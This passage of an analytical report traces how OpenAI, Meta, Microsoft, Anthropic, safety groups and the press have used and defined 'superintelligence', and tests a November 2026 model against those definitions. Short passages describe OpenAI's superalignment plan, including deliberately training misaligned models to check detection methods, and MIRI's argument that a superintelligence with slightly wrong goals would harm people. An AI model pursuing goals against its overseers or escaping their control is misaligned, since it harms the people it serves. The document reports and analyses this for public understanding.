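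This gave the two companies opposite interests in the definition. OpenAI could gain from declaring AGI early, because Microsoft's rights did not extend to it, and Microsoft could gain from delay. According to Hanna and Bender, a leaked agreement used a much more precise test than the one in OpenAI's charter, which was whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit. Profit can be checked, but it is an odd measure of intelligence, because a mediocre system could pass by selling advertising to billions of people and a brilliant one could fail if competitors forced down its price.

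The contract might have made "superintelligence" a more attractive word than "AGI". If Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that AGI had arrived, he would raise a legal question about Microsoft's rights, but he could promise superintelligence without doing so. The leak came in late December 2024, and Altman's "Reflections" followed on 5 January.

The evidence is again only timing, and the post itself counts against the theory. Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, which he would hardly have said if he were trying to avoid the term. Zuckerberg and Wu also adopted the word "superintelligence", and neither had a contract with OpenAI.

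Microsoft's case is different because its old agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI on its own. On 28 October 2025 the two companies published new terms that removed this restriction. The new terms also required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models to 2032, including models built after AGI. Suleyman announced his superintelligence team nine days after the terms were published.

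The new contract explains why Microsoft could start the project, but not why Suleyman called it superintelligence. That name would not have got around the old restriction, since a superintelligence would also meet any ordinary definition of AGI. Under the new terms, he could also have announced an AGI team. He may have wanted to match Meta and OpenAI, or thought "superintelligence" better described what he planned.

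### Sincere belief and the results of 2026

A company can profit from a claim and still believe it. Most drug companies believe in their drugs, and regulators test them anyway. Bender and Hanna allow for this, writing that some investors are probably following fashion but that others are "true believers" with more money than they need.

Altman's history is also evidence that he is sincere. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no AI model to sell then. He has much more to gain from such statements now, but he did not invent the belief to please investors.

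Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expresses both the fear and the ambition in his newsletter. *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) calls it "hubris or insanity" to think that building this technology carries no risk, then describes building it as one of the best ways for humanity to advance. To Bender and Hanna, this combination looks like a sales technique. But a person who believed both things would write the same, and it is impossible to tell from the words alone which reading is right.

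Recent results are better evidence, although companies' own accounts of them should be read carefully. In May 2026 Google said that a team of AI agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues found that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs, and had not reported checking whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems available online.

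Google's headline claim was marketing. But the same critics concluded that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Their concession is more credible than Google's post because they are careful about the details and have no reason to flatter the company.

Hanna was right to be suspicious of another popular result. On the podcast, she read out Clark's comparison of scores on SWE-bench, a test of whether models can fix real software problems. The best score was about 2% in late 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had since reached 93.9%. She objected that high scores on such tests are weak evidence that models can do real work, and a listener added that the models had trained on the answers. OpenAI had already said in February 2026 that the version of the test most companies use no longer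 measured coding ability well, partly because leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

It also found many faulty tests that reject correct solutions, which would lower scores. Flawed benchmarks can exaggerate progress, but they can't explain why agents now finish long pieces of work that nobody designed as a test. On the podcast, Bender described agents as "synthetic text extruding machines" that are connected to other software and take "random actions". That description is increasingly hard to reconcile with what Kapoor and Narayanan report.

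None of this makes today's systems superintelligent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's distinction between a superintelligence and a "savant" system, which is superhuman in some applications and far below people in others. A savant that wrote software better than any programmer would be powerful and possibly dangerous, but it would not meet Bostrom's definition. The paper also rejects the assumption that AI must progress in a straight line from narrow skill to human-level ability and then to superintelligence.

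In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell credits AI systems with gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and progress in weather prediction and drug design, but denies that a model that appears to understand language must understand it as people do. Her objection matters less for Bostrom's definition, which depends on performance, not understanding.

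Companies could still be right that powerful systems will lead to superintelligence, for example by automating AI research. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) divides the case for catastrophe into an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment, and examines each separately. The coding results bear mainly on the first, because they make it more believable that AI could speed up its own development. Superintelligence and lethal misalignment need separate evidence. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) expects AI to do more and more of the work of building AI, but argues that even fully automating this research would not be enough to produce superintelligence.

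Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Reed's conclusion. They think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, in laws, institutions and the time it takes people to change how they work, so a system could not remove these limits by improving its own design. But they admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

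## Whether there was a reversal

The dates only partly support the account that safety institutions dropped the word "superintelligence" and companies then picked it up. That account fits the suspicion that companies adopted the word because it sells, in which case they should have started using it when it became useful to them. OpenAI was writing about superintelligence in 2023, well before Meta and Microsoft took up the word. Government institutes had never made it their own term, and some of the nonprofits that warn about superintelligence used the word throughout.

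### OpenAI's use of the word before 2025

Altman wrote two posts on the subject in 2015, before OpenAI existed. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he used the term "superhuman machine intelligence", or SMI. The word "superintelligence" appears only in the title of Bostrom's book, which Altman recommended. He explained in a footnote that he disliked the word "artificial" because it seems to imply something that isn't real or isn't very good.

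Altman meant much the same thing as Bostrom, though. He feared a machine that was indifferent to people and wiped them out while pursuing some other goal. Because software might learn to improve itself, he found it hard to say whether such a machine was ten years away or a hundred. In the second post, reprinted in *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, he discussed the need for regulation. Dating his interest by searching for the word "superintelligence" would miss most of this.

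The word entered OpenAI's own posts in 2023. *Planning for AGI and beyond* said the company's mission was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, but according to TIME it also warned of "a misaligned superintelligent AGI". In that phrase, superintelligence is a stronger kind of AGI. By May, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had separated the two in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), defining superintelligence as future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI".

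They made three proposals. The leading developers should coordinate, perhaps through a joint government project or by agreeing to limit how much AI capability grows each year. An international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear inspectorate, should inspect any project above a set level of capability or computing power. Researchers should work out how to make a superintelligence safe, which nobody yet knew how to do. Models well below the threshold would need no licence.

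The three men also explained why OpenAI was building this technology. They expected it to lead to a much better world, and they thought it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop anyone from creating superintelligence. Because the cost of building it was falling every year and more developers were joining in, they thought stopping them all would take something like a global surveillance regime. OpenAI's leaders therefore had an argument against a prohibition more than two years before FLI asked for one. The technology site The Decoder concluded in *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* that superintelligence was the company's "real goal".

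In July 2023 OpenAI gave a team the job of making superintelligence safe. It put Sutskever and Jan Leike in charge and promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). OpenAI's training methods relied on people judging the models' behaviour, but people could not reliably judge a system much smarter than themselves. The team therefore planned to build an AI researcher about as capable as a human one and have it do much of the work of aligning stronger systems.

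Under the plan, people would use some AI systems to help evaluate others. The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the models. It would also train misaligned models on purpose, to check that its methods caught them. In a footnote, Leike and Sutskever said they had chosen "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress "a much higher capability level". They did not know how quickly AI would develop, so they preferred to prepare for the harder case.

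That November Altman told the *Financial Times* that he spent half his time researching "how to build superintelligence", according to OODA Loop, a technology and security site. By the end of 2023 OpenAI also had a proposal for governing superintelligence and a team for controlling it, so Altman's post of January 2025 was not the company's first use of the word.

### The retreat of May 2024

OpenAI's superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left the company in May 2024, and Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported on 17 May that the team no longer existed as a separate group. OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

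Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to the promised computing power. One of them said OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. These accounts come from anonymous sources close to a team that had just been closed, so OpenAI's side may be missing. But their agreement on the main point is fairly good evidence that OpenAI was more willing to use the word "superintelligence" than to fund the team's work.

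Eleven days after the Axios report, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, told the *Financial Times* that the company's mission was AGI, adding, "I would not say our mission is to build superintelligence". She described AGI as able to do the cognitive tasks a human could do today, and superintelligence as "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than people. The newspaper's report, which OODA Loop reproduces, said she seemed to be backtracking on Altman's remarks.

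This is the clearest evidence of a reversal at any one company, but it is weaker than it looks. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, covered the interview under the headline "OpenAI No Longer Pursuing Superintelligence", but Makanju had spoken only about the mission. Her answer was accurate, since the company's charter had given AGI as the mission since 2018. She was also speaking while OpenAI was trying to reassure policymakers after several safety researchers had quit. Nobody has shown that OpenAI's research plans changed. In September Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible within "a few thousand days" (three thousand days is a little over eight years).

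Sutskever kept using the word after he left OpenAI. On 19 June 2024, three weeks after Makanju's interview, he announced a company called Safe Superintelligence Inc. with Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI (Fortune (2024)). On its website, the company describes superintelligence as "within reach" and a safe one as its only goal and product. It plans to make its systems more capable as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

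Safe Superintelligence is hard to fit into an account of two opposing sides, because its founders consider it both a safety project and an AI company. It made superintelligence its formal mission six months before Altman wrote that OpenAI was turning its aim beyond AGI, and OpenAI has still not changed its own formal mission to superintelligence.

### Where OpenAI kept "AGI"

OpenAI's formal documents changed much less than Altman's posts. In OpenAI's *Ten years*, dated 11 December 2025, Altman wrote that in ten more years the company was "almost certain to build superintelligence". A few lines later, he described its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

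OpenAI used both terms again in *Our principles*, published in April 2026. It used "superintelligence" when warning that a "small handful of companies" could end up controlling the technology, and "truly general AI" when promising to put it in as many hands as possible. Euronews (2026) reported the warning prominently. OpenAI's (2026) public policy agenda, set out on 3 June, again opened with a mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone.

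OpenAI had ordinary reasons to leave its mission statement alone, since rewriting one takes more work than publishing a blog post and the company's contract with Microsoft had depended on the meaning of "AGI". Still, someone who read only the charter and the policy agenda would not know that the company had a new goal.

### Meta, Microsoft and the decline of "AGI"

Meta and Microsoft changed their language more sharply. In January 2024, Zuckerberg described Meta's long-term aim as building general intelligence. Eighteen months later, he named its AI organisation Meta Superintelligence Labs. Fortune called this a rebranding and described Microsoft's announcement in November 2025 as the latest example.

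Microsoft, whose researchers had claimed to see "sparks of AGI" in GPT-4, made a similar shift. In January 2025 TIME quoted Suleyman as saying that the uncertainty about whether current hardware could achieve AGI was so high that categorical declarations felt "ungrounded" and "over the top". Ten months later he was leading a superintelligence team at Microsoft. He had moved from doubting claims about AGI to naming his team after something beyond it, though he had not contradicted himself, since announcing a goal is different from predicting success. In his November essay, Suleyman wrote that in 2025 it felt like "everyone in AI" was talking about superintelligence.

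The older term, "AGI", was falling out of favor over the same months. Companies had been very attached to it. OpenAI's head of sales had named her team the "AGI Sherpas", and Sutskever had led researchers in chants of "Feel the AGI!" Altman had called the term "very sloppy" around the time of his January post, and Fortune (2025) reported that by August 2025 he had decided it was not useful. Some of the rise of "superintelligence" therefore looks like the word replacing "AGI", roughly as Hanna and Bender had predicted. It can't all be replacement, because OpenAI had used both words in 2023 and explained the difference.

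### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI". When he published his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024, ITPro's *I think most people are underestimating how bad the risks could be* reported that he disliked the term AGI and wanted to avoid grandiose claims and the baggage of science fiction. It also noted that Amodei and Altman had both published essays about the future while their companies were seeking funding. If the essays helped to raise money, they evidently did not need the word "superintelligence" to do so.

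Amodei's main term had not changed by the middle of 2026. He used it again in January, when he looked back on the earlier essay in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* found the new essay entirely consistent with Amodei's previous statements. Amodei did use the adjective, however. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him worrying about a world in which everyone has a "superintelligent genius in their pocket". In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was still writing about "Powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which he thought could arrive within a year or two.

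Amodei describes something close to superintelligence. In the June essay he considers the economic effects of AI that can do "most cognitive tasks far better than humans". Bostrom would require "virtually all domains" instead of most tasks, but few other people would notice the difference. Amodei's choice of words therefore shows little about whether Anthropic's ambitions are smaller than OpenAI's.

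Amodei proposes that independent testers check large models for four dangers: cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. A regulator could apply these tests without deciding whether a model was superintelligent, much as the British government argued in 2023 that it could deal with dangerous models without settling what counted as AGI. Amodei compares his system to the one for approving aircraft, and says governments might need stricter measures if AI came to resemble weaponizable nuclear material. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also drew on nuclear regulation in 2023, but they gave superintelligence as the reason.

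Google DeepMind mostly kept to AGI. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by its researchers, ranks general systems by the share of people they outperform and uses "artificial superintelligence" only for the top level, where a system outperforms everyone. As late as April 2025, three months after Altman's post, the company set out its safety plans in a long paper on "AGI safety and security". That paper considered systems as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults, which many people would call nearly superintelligent. *Levels of AGI* and OpenAI's early 2023 post both treat superintelligence as the far end of AGI, so a company can work towards it while still calling its goal AGI.

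### Organisations that kept the word

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has the longest record. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it under another name in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. He then began to worry that future systems could become superintelligent and dangerous, and from 2005 the institute worked on managing those risks. This was a reversal, but it was about whether to speed up AI development and came two decades before the companies' announcements.

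In January 2024 MIRI announced that it was prioritizing policy and public communication, and called for an international agreement to halt progress towards "smarter-than-human" AI. In September 2025, five weeks before FLI published the Statement, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers train modern AI systems instead of designing them part by part, so nobody can choose exactly which goals a system ends up with. In their view, a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have no reason to spare people whose land, energy and materials it could use.

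Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mean the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* literally, but only for a superintelligence built with methods like today's. Odd behaviour in current models supports the book's claim about training better than its claim that everyone would die, which depends on what a far more capable system would want and be able to do. However, the book clearly shows that MIRI's leaders had not dropped superintelligence as a subject when the companies took up the word.

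The Center for AI Safety had not dropped the word either. Two months after its 2023 statement on extinction, it explained in its newsletter (*AISN #14*) how superintelligence differs from AGI. In March 2025 its director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote a paper on superintelligence with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, who was still running Scale AI.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks" and treat it as a matter of national security. They reason that a country racing to build it would put everyone at risk if it lost control of the system, and could dominate everyone else if it kept control. Its rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project first, by hacking the computers that train the system or, in the extreme, bombing the data centre.

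A government that expected this would have less reason to try. The three men call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate, let rivals see into one another's data centres, and build those centres far from cities. They also want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and secure America's supply.

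The plan requires each government to notice a dangerous project in time and to judge correctly how its rival will respond to an attack. Detection was easier under nuclear deterrence because a missile launch is hard to mistake for ordinary business, whereas a data centre training a superintelligence could look much like one training a new commercial chatbot.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that voluntary pauses could not stop the race, and that corporations were already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence. They were not campaigning for a prohibition. Three months later, Wang took charge of Meta's new laboratory. The timing alone can't show whether he brought the word with him. But he had called superintelligence possibly the most precarious technology since the nuclear bomb and then went to work on it, so the word did not simply pass from people who warned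 about superintelligence to people who wanted to build it.

### The version that survives

| Actor | Main wording through 2024 | Wording from 2025 | Where the later wording appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI, with superintelligence in several 2023 posts | Superintelligence as an aim from 5 January 2025 | Altman's posts; the formal mission is still AGI |
| Meta | General intelligence | Superintelligence from 30 June 2025 | Name of its AI division, memo, public letters |
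| Microsoft | AGI | Humanist superintelligence from 6 November 2025 | Team name and Suleyman's essay |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | Powerful AI, at least to June 2026 | Amodei's essays |
| Google DeepMind | AGI | AGI, at least to April 2025 | Research papers |
| British and American institutes | Frontier AI, safety | Security in Britain, standards and innovation in the US | Names and official announcements |
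| MIRI | Superintelligence, smarter-than-human AI | Superintelligence | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| FLI's main public appeals | Systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Superintelligence from 22 October 2025 | The Statement |

The British and American safety institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names, not "superintelligence", and that change had different consequences. Altman also announced OpenAI's new aim almost six weeks before the British institute changed its name and five months before the American one did, so he could not have been filling a gap they had left.

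Meta and Microsoft picked up the word between June and November 2025, in the names of their teams and in their leaders' public writing. OpenAI is better described as returning to it. Its leaders used the word freely in 2023, Makanju denied in May 2024 that superintelligence was the company's mission, and Altman embraced it as an aim just over seven months later. That reversal took place in interviews and blog posts. It does not fit Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so it does not describe the whole industry.

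OpenAI also changed what it used the word for. In 2023 it appeared mostly in documents about preventing a disaster. Leike and Sutskever mentioned possible human extinction in the second paragraph of their announcement, and the governance post proposed international inspections. In January 2025 Altman used the word for "the glorious future" that OpenAI's staff were there to build. The 2023 posts also promised great prosperity, and the 2025 post also asked for great care. But OpenAI created its superintelligence team in 2023 to control the technology, while the teams that Meta and Microsoft named after it in 2025 were meant to build it.

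FLI also moved towards the word "superintelligence". Its 2023 pause letter did not rely on the word, and FLI first called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, nine months after Altman's post and less than four months after Zuckerberg's memo.

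## Whether the two sides mean the same thing

FLI wants to prohibit what the companies say they are building, which makes sense only if both use "superintelligence" to mean roughly the same thing. OpenAI and Meta have each given a definition about as demanding as the Statement's. Microsoft uses the word in several senses, one of which covers systems that FLI would welcome.

### The definitions

In the Statement's context paragraph, the Future of Life Institute describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the press release, Hardin changed "essentially all" to "most" and left out "significantly". Neither definition mentions autonomy.

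In 2023 OpenAI's leaders defined superintelligence only by comparison with AGI. The company gave a fuller definition in an April 2026 policy paper, which OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) introduces as early ideas for the move "toward superintelligence". The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* quotes the definition as systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when AI assists them". The last five words make the definition much stricter, but Goldman (2026) left them out in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*.

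OpenAI's definition doesn't list tasks, but Altman has given examples. At a summit in New Delhi, he said a superintelligence could eventually run a major company better than any executive, "certainly me" (Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*). His second example was outperforming top scientists at research (Outlook Business, *By 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could reside*). He thought "early versions of true superintelligence" might be a couple of years away.

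Altman wrote in November 2025 that some existing AI systems could beat the smartest humans at very hard intellectual contests, according to Business Today's *‘We’ve crossed a major threshold’* (2025). That June, he had called ChatGPT "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived", in the sense that hundreds of millions of people relied on it (The Washington Times, 2025). He still placed superintelligence in the future, so he evidently meant more by the word than winning some contests or having great influence.

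On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg described a much more ambitious system to investors than to readers of Meta's public letter. In the letter, he wrote that developing superintelligence was "now in sight" and promised everyone a personal one that would understand their goals and help achieve them. He did not say how capable it would have to be. Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025) reported that he defined superintelligence on a call with investors as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". A transcript, Statement Dog's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2025 Q2*, shows that he added this definition to a sentence otherwise almost identical to one in the letter, then immediately turned to personal superintelligence.

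Suleyman used the word in three senses in his November 2025 essay. Superintelligence in general would go "far beyond human-level performance across all conceivable activities". Microsoft's humanist superintelligence would be "incredibly advanced" but would tend towards specific domains and have limited autonomy. His main example, medical superintelligence, would plan well in working clinics and diagnose the full range of illnesses at "expert level", which is a lower standard than his general definition sets.

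Journalists' definitions of superintelligence vary widely. In June 2025 Bloomberg Law described systems that complete tasks "as well as or even better than humans", a standard that calculators already meet in arithmetic. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) describes software that outperforms humans "at all kinds of tasks" and adds that it does not yet exist. Goldman and Kahn's *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (2025) describes the most capable systems of the three, which might be "wiser than all of humanity combined".

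| Definition | Compared with | Range of tasks | Margin | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement's context paragraph (Future of Life Institute) | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significant | Not required |
| FLI press release (Hardin) | All humans | Most cognitive tasks | Any | Not required |
| OpenAI, April 2026 (The Decoder) | Smartest humans with AI's help | Not given | Any | Not required |
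| Meta, to investors (Axios) | "Human intelligence" | Every way | Any | Not required |
| Meta, personal superintelligence (Meta) | Nobody | Whatever the user wants | None given | User directs it |
| Microsoft, superintelligence in general (Suleyman) | Human-level performance | All conceivable activities | Far beyond | Not explicit, but it keeps learning |
| Microsoft, humanist superintelligence (Suleyman) | Nobody | Tends towards specific domains | None given | Limited |
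| Microsoft, medical superintelligence (Suleyman) | Medical experts | Diagnosis and clinical planning | Matching is enough | Limited |
| Press, June 2025 (Bloomberg Law) | Humans | Unspecified tasks | Matching is enough | Not required |
| Press, April 2026 (Bloomberg Law) | Humans | All kinds of tasks | Any | Not required |
| Press, November 2025 (Goldman and Kahn) | All of humanity combined | Not given | Any | Not required |

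### "Most" tasks or "essentially all"

Suppose a regulator lists 100 cognitive tasks, and a new system beats every human at 60 of them. It writes software, drafts contracts and proves theorems better than anyone, but it is worse than a good professional at managing staff, teaching children and working out what a client wants. FLI's prohibition would cover this system under the press release's definition of superintelligence, but under the context paragraph's definition it is not a superintelligence, and a company could build and sell it.

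Many valuable products could fall between those two definitions. The system Ball expects by about 2030, which would have largely solved mathematics and would reason about law better than anyone, might well be one of them. His fear that a ban would cover it is much better founded if the ban uses the "most" definition.

"Most" also depends on how the regulator counts tasks. If she lists programming in each computer language as a separate task, a system that is good only at programming could outperform people at most tasks on her list. "Essentially all" is harder to manipulate this way, but it doesn't specify which exceptions matter. A system that beats everyone at everything except poetry is much more dangerous than one whose only weakness is long-term planning.

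The word "significantly" causes a different problem. People already do many everyday mental tasks almost perfectly, such as adding up a short bill or following a simple instruction, so no machine can be much more accurate. Read literally, the context paragraph might therefore describe something nobody could build. A regulator would have to count speed and cost as part of performance, or leave out the easy tasks.

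Both of FLI's definitions also leave out systems with only a few dangerous abilities, a problem the British government raised about AGI in 2023. An AI that surpassed everyone only at AI research would be legal, even though it could help its developer build the superintelligence FLI wants to prevent.

### One person, the best person or everyone together

The comparison group matters as much as the range of tasks. In Hardin's press release, Bengio forecasts that AI could soon surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks", which is a stage before superintelligence. A prohibition that used ordinary people as its standard would apply much earlier than the one he signed, and would probably cover many commercial chatbots.

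FLI compares AI with "all humans", which most naturally means each of them. On that reading, a system would have to beat the best chemist at chemistry and the best lawyer at law. No single person is the best at both, so this is much harder than being more knowledgeable overall than any one person. A chatbot that can discuss medicine, tax law and medieval history at a good student's level already covers more subjects than anyone alive, but a specialist in any of those subjects can still correct it.

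"All humans" could also mean everyone working together, as in Goldman and Kahn's version. That reading would make the prohibition far weaker. A company could legally build a system that out-thought every individual scientist, and that might already be very hard to control, as long as the world's scientists could still do better as a group.

A company could also cross the collective threshold without developing anything new, for example by running a million copies of a model about as good as a competent chemist. No copy would beat the best human chemist, but together they might search for new drugs faster than the whole profession. A rule about development alone would not cover this, because the decisive step would be buying computers.

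Altman made a claim of this collective kind in New Delhi when he said that by the end of 2028, more of the world's "intellectual capacity" could be inside data centres than outside. Angelo paraphrased this as surpassing the intelligence of most humans, which is a different claim, because a data centre full of average minds could have an enormous total capacity without containing a superintelligence.

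OpenAI's formal definition instead compares AI with the smartest humans assisted by AI. This is close to the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, although they doubt that any AI will usefully outperform such people. If a patent lawyer uses the same system that OpenAI wants to classify, accepts its good work and corrects even a few of its mistakes, they do better together than the system does alone. The system outperforms the pair only if her changes make its work worse or slow it down, as a human partner's now do in chess.

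OpenAI's wording doesn't specify which AI the lawyer gets. If she can use the latest model, the standard is a demanding test of whether people still contribute anything. It is lower if she has only last year's model.

### Testing a leading model of November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives Anthropic's own scores and advises readers to treat them as claims. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the model led an independent index run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the model led at the maximum setting for how long it could work on each answer, but tied with its rivals at 62 one setting lower.

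| Test | What it measures | Fable 5.2's score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard academic questions | 74.2% | Anthropic's figure; model could use tools |
| OSWorld 2.1 | Operating a computer | 89.3% | Anthropic's figure |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Software engineering | 69.9% | Anthropic's figure |
| AutomationBench | Automating office work | 51.4%, against 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | Anthropic's figures |
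| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability | 65 | Independent; maximum setting |

None of these scores compares Fable 5.2 with people, although nearly every definition requires such a comparison. A score of 51.4% would be superhuman if the best professional scored 40%, but poor if the best professional scored 95%. The index doesn't make this comparison either. It combines nine tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and a score of 65 does not mean 65% of human ability.

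A test of professional work gives a better idea of what leading models still can't do. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested models in eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and finance, using 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers that were meant to represent real work in each field. On 2 November, a week before Fable 5.2 came out, the best model scored 12%. People do this work for a living, so the score suggests that the models were well behind good professionals, though it can't prove this without human scores for comparison.

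*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then took the lead, despite being bad at software engineering. Noam Brown of OpenAI claimed only that it "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains", not in most or essentially all of them.

On this evidence, the definitions give very different answers for Fable 5.2:

- **The Statement's context paragraph: no.** The model would have to be well ahead of the best people at nearly everything, and the results from professional work suggest that leading models are not.
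- **FLI's press release: almost certainly no.** The answer could change with the list of tasks. A list full of academic questions would favour the model, and one full of chip design and legal work would not.
- **OpenAI's definition: no.** An expert using Fable 5.2 could submit its good answers and repair some of the bad ones. With the shorter wording in Goldman's article, the answer could be yes, because no range of tasks is given and the model may well beat the smartest humans at some.
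- **Meta's definition for investors: no.** One important way in which people are still better is enough to fail it.
- **Meta's personal superintelligence: arguably yes.** An assistant with access to someone's calendar and messages could learn their goals and help with them, and the public letter sets no higher standard.
- **Microsoft's general definition: no.** Fable 5.2 is not far beyond human level at all conceivable activities.
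- **Microsoft's humanist superintelligence: unclear.** The model is certainly very advanced, but these tests don't show whether it stays within human-set limits.
- **Microsoft's medical superintelligence: unclear.** None of the five results measures diagnosis or clinical planning.
- **Bloomberg's 2025 wording: yes.** Fable 5.2 does many tasks at least as well as people. It could also meet the 2026 wording if "all kinds" means many different kinds, although Bloomberg said then that no such software existed.
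- **Wiser than all of humanity combined: no.** thezvi judged GPT-6.2 Astra very intelligent but not at all wise, because it solved extremely hard problems and then misunderstood what the user wanted. More intelligence of the same kind would not necessarily fix that.

A newspaper reader could therefore conclude that superintelligence was already on sale in November 2026, while a reader of the Statement would conclude that nobody had built it.

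### Whether Meta's plan would fall under the Statement

Judged only by the July 2025 letter, Meta's promised assistant might not fall under the Statement, because software that runs in a pair of glasses and helps its owner become a better friend could be useful without outperforming anyone. The Statement would certainly not cover the recommendation systems that Zuckerberg credited on the investor call with a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook, although Gordon-Levitt said that companies really meant such products when they spoke of superintelligence.

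Zuckerberg's definition for investors would put the system inside the Statement's prohibition, because an AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way would also surpass it at essentially all cognitive tasks. The only doubt is whose intelligence he meant. If he meant an average person's, the system could still be worse than specialists and fall outside the prohibition, but "in every way" would be an odd description of such a modest goal.

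The word "personal" doesn't change this, though it makes Meta's goal sound gentler. It describes who would direct the system and who would benefit from it, while the Statement covers development, whoever the customers are. Meta would have to develop a superintelligence before it could give one to everybody.

### Whether Microsoft's plan would fall under it

A ban based on either of FLI's definitions would allow Microsoft's medical superintelligence, because medicine is only one field. FLI would probably call it a tool. In the press release, Hardin asks for controllable AI tools that solve problems in "health, energy, education, and beyond". Suleyman's three main applications are medicine, clean energy and a companion that would, among other things, transform how people learn. The lists are nearly the same, so one side uses "superintelligence" for much of what the other proposes instead of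 it.

Suleyman has narrowed the goal by rejecting a system "designed to beat all humans at all tasks". The Statement would not apply to a company that built only separate systems for diagnosis and energy. It is harder to tell whether Microsoft has accepted that limit. Suleyman wrote that its systems would "tend towards" specific domains, which does not rule out a general one, and an AI companion that helps anyone learn, work and feel supported is already very general.

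His shorter statements leave out the restriction. *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (Suleyman, 2025) promises "the safest, most capable systems that keep humans in control" and mentions no particular fields. Suleyman told Axios that Microsoft planned "frontier models", and told Goldman and Kahn that he wanted a team working at "the absolute frontier". In practice, frontier models are general-purpose. A Microsoft model that surpassed everyone at nearly everything would fall under the Statement even if the company sold it as separate medical and energy products that each looked like a tool.

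Limiting a system's autonomy would not exempt it from FLI's definition of superintelligence. A machine that answered questions better than any expert in almost every field would still meet the definition even if it never acted without permission. So would a sufficiently capable version of Bengio's Scientist AI.

Some signatories seem to have been objecting to something narrower. Moore opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", and Fry said superintelligence would "by definition" be a power people could neither understand nor control. The Statement itself allows for a controllable superintelligence, but under Fry's definition the Statement's first condition could never be met, and Suleyman's controllable superintelligence would be a contradiction.

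## What the public wants, and how the question is worded

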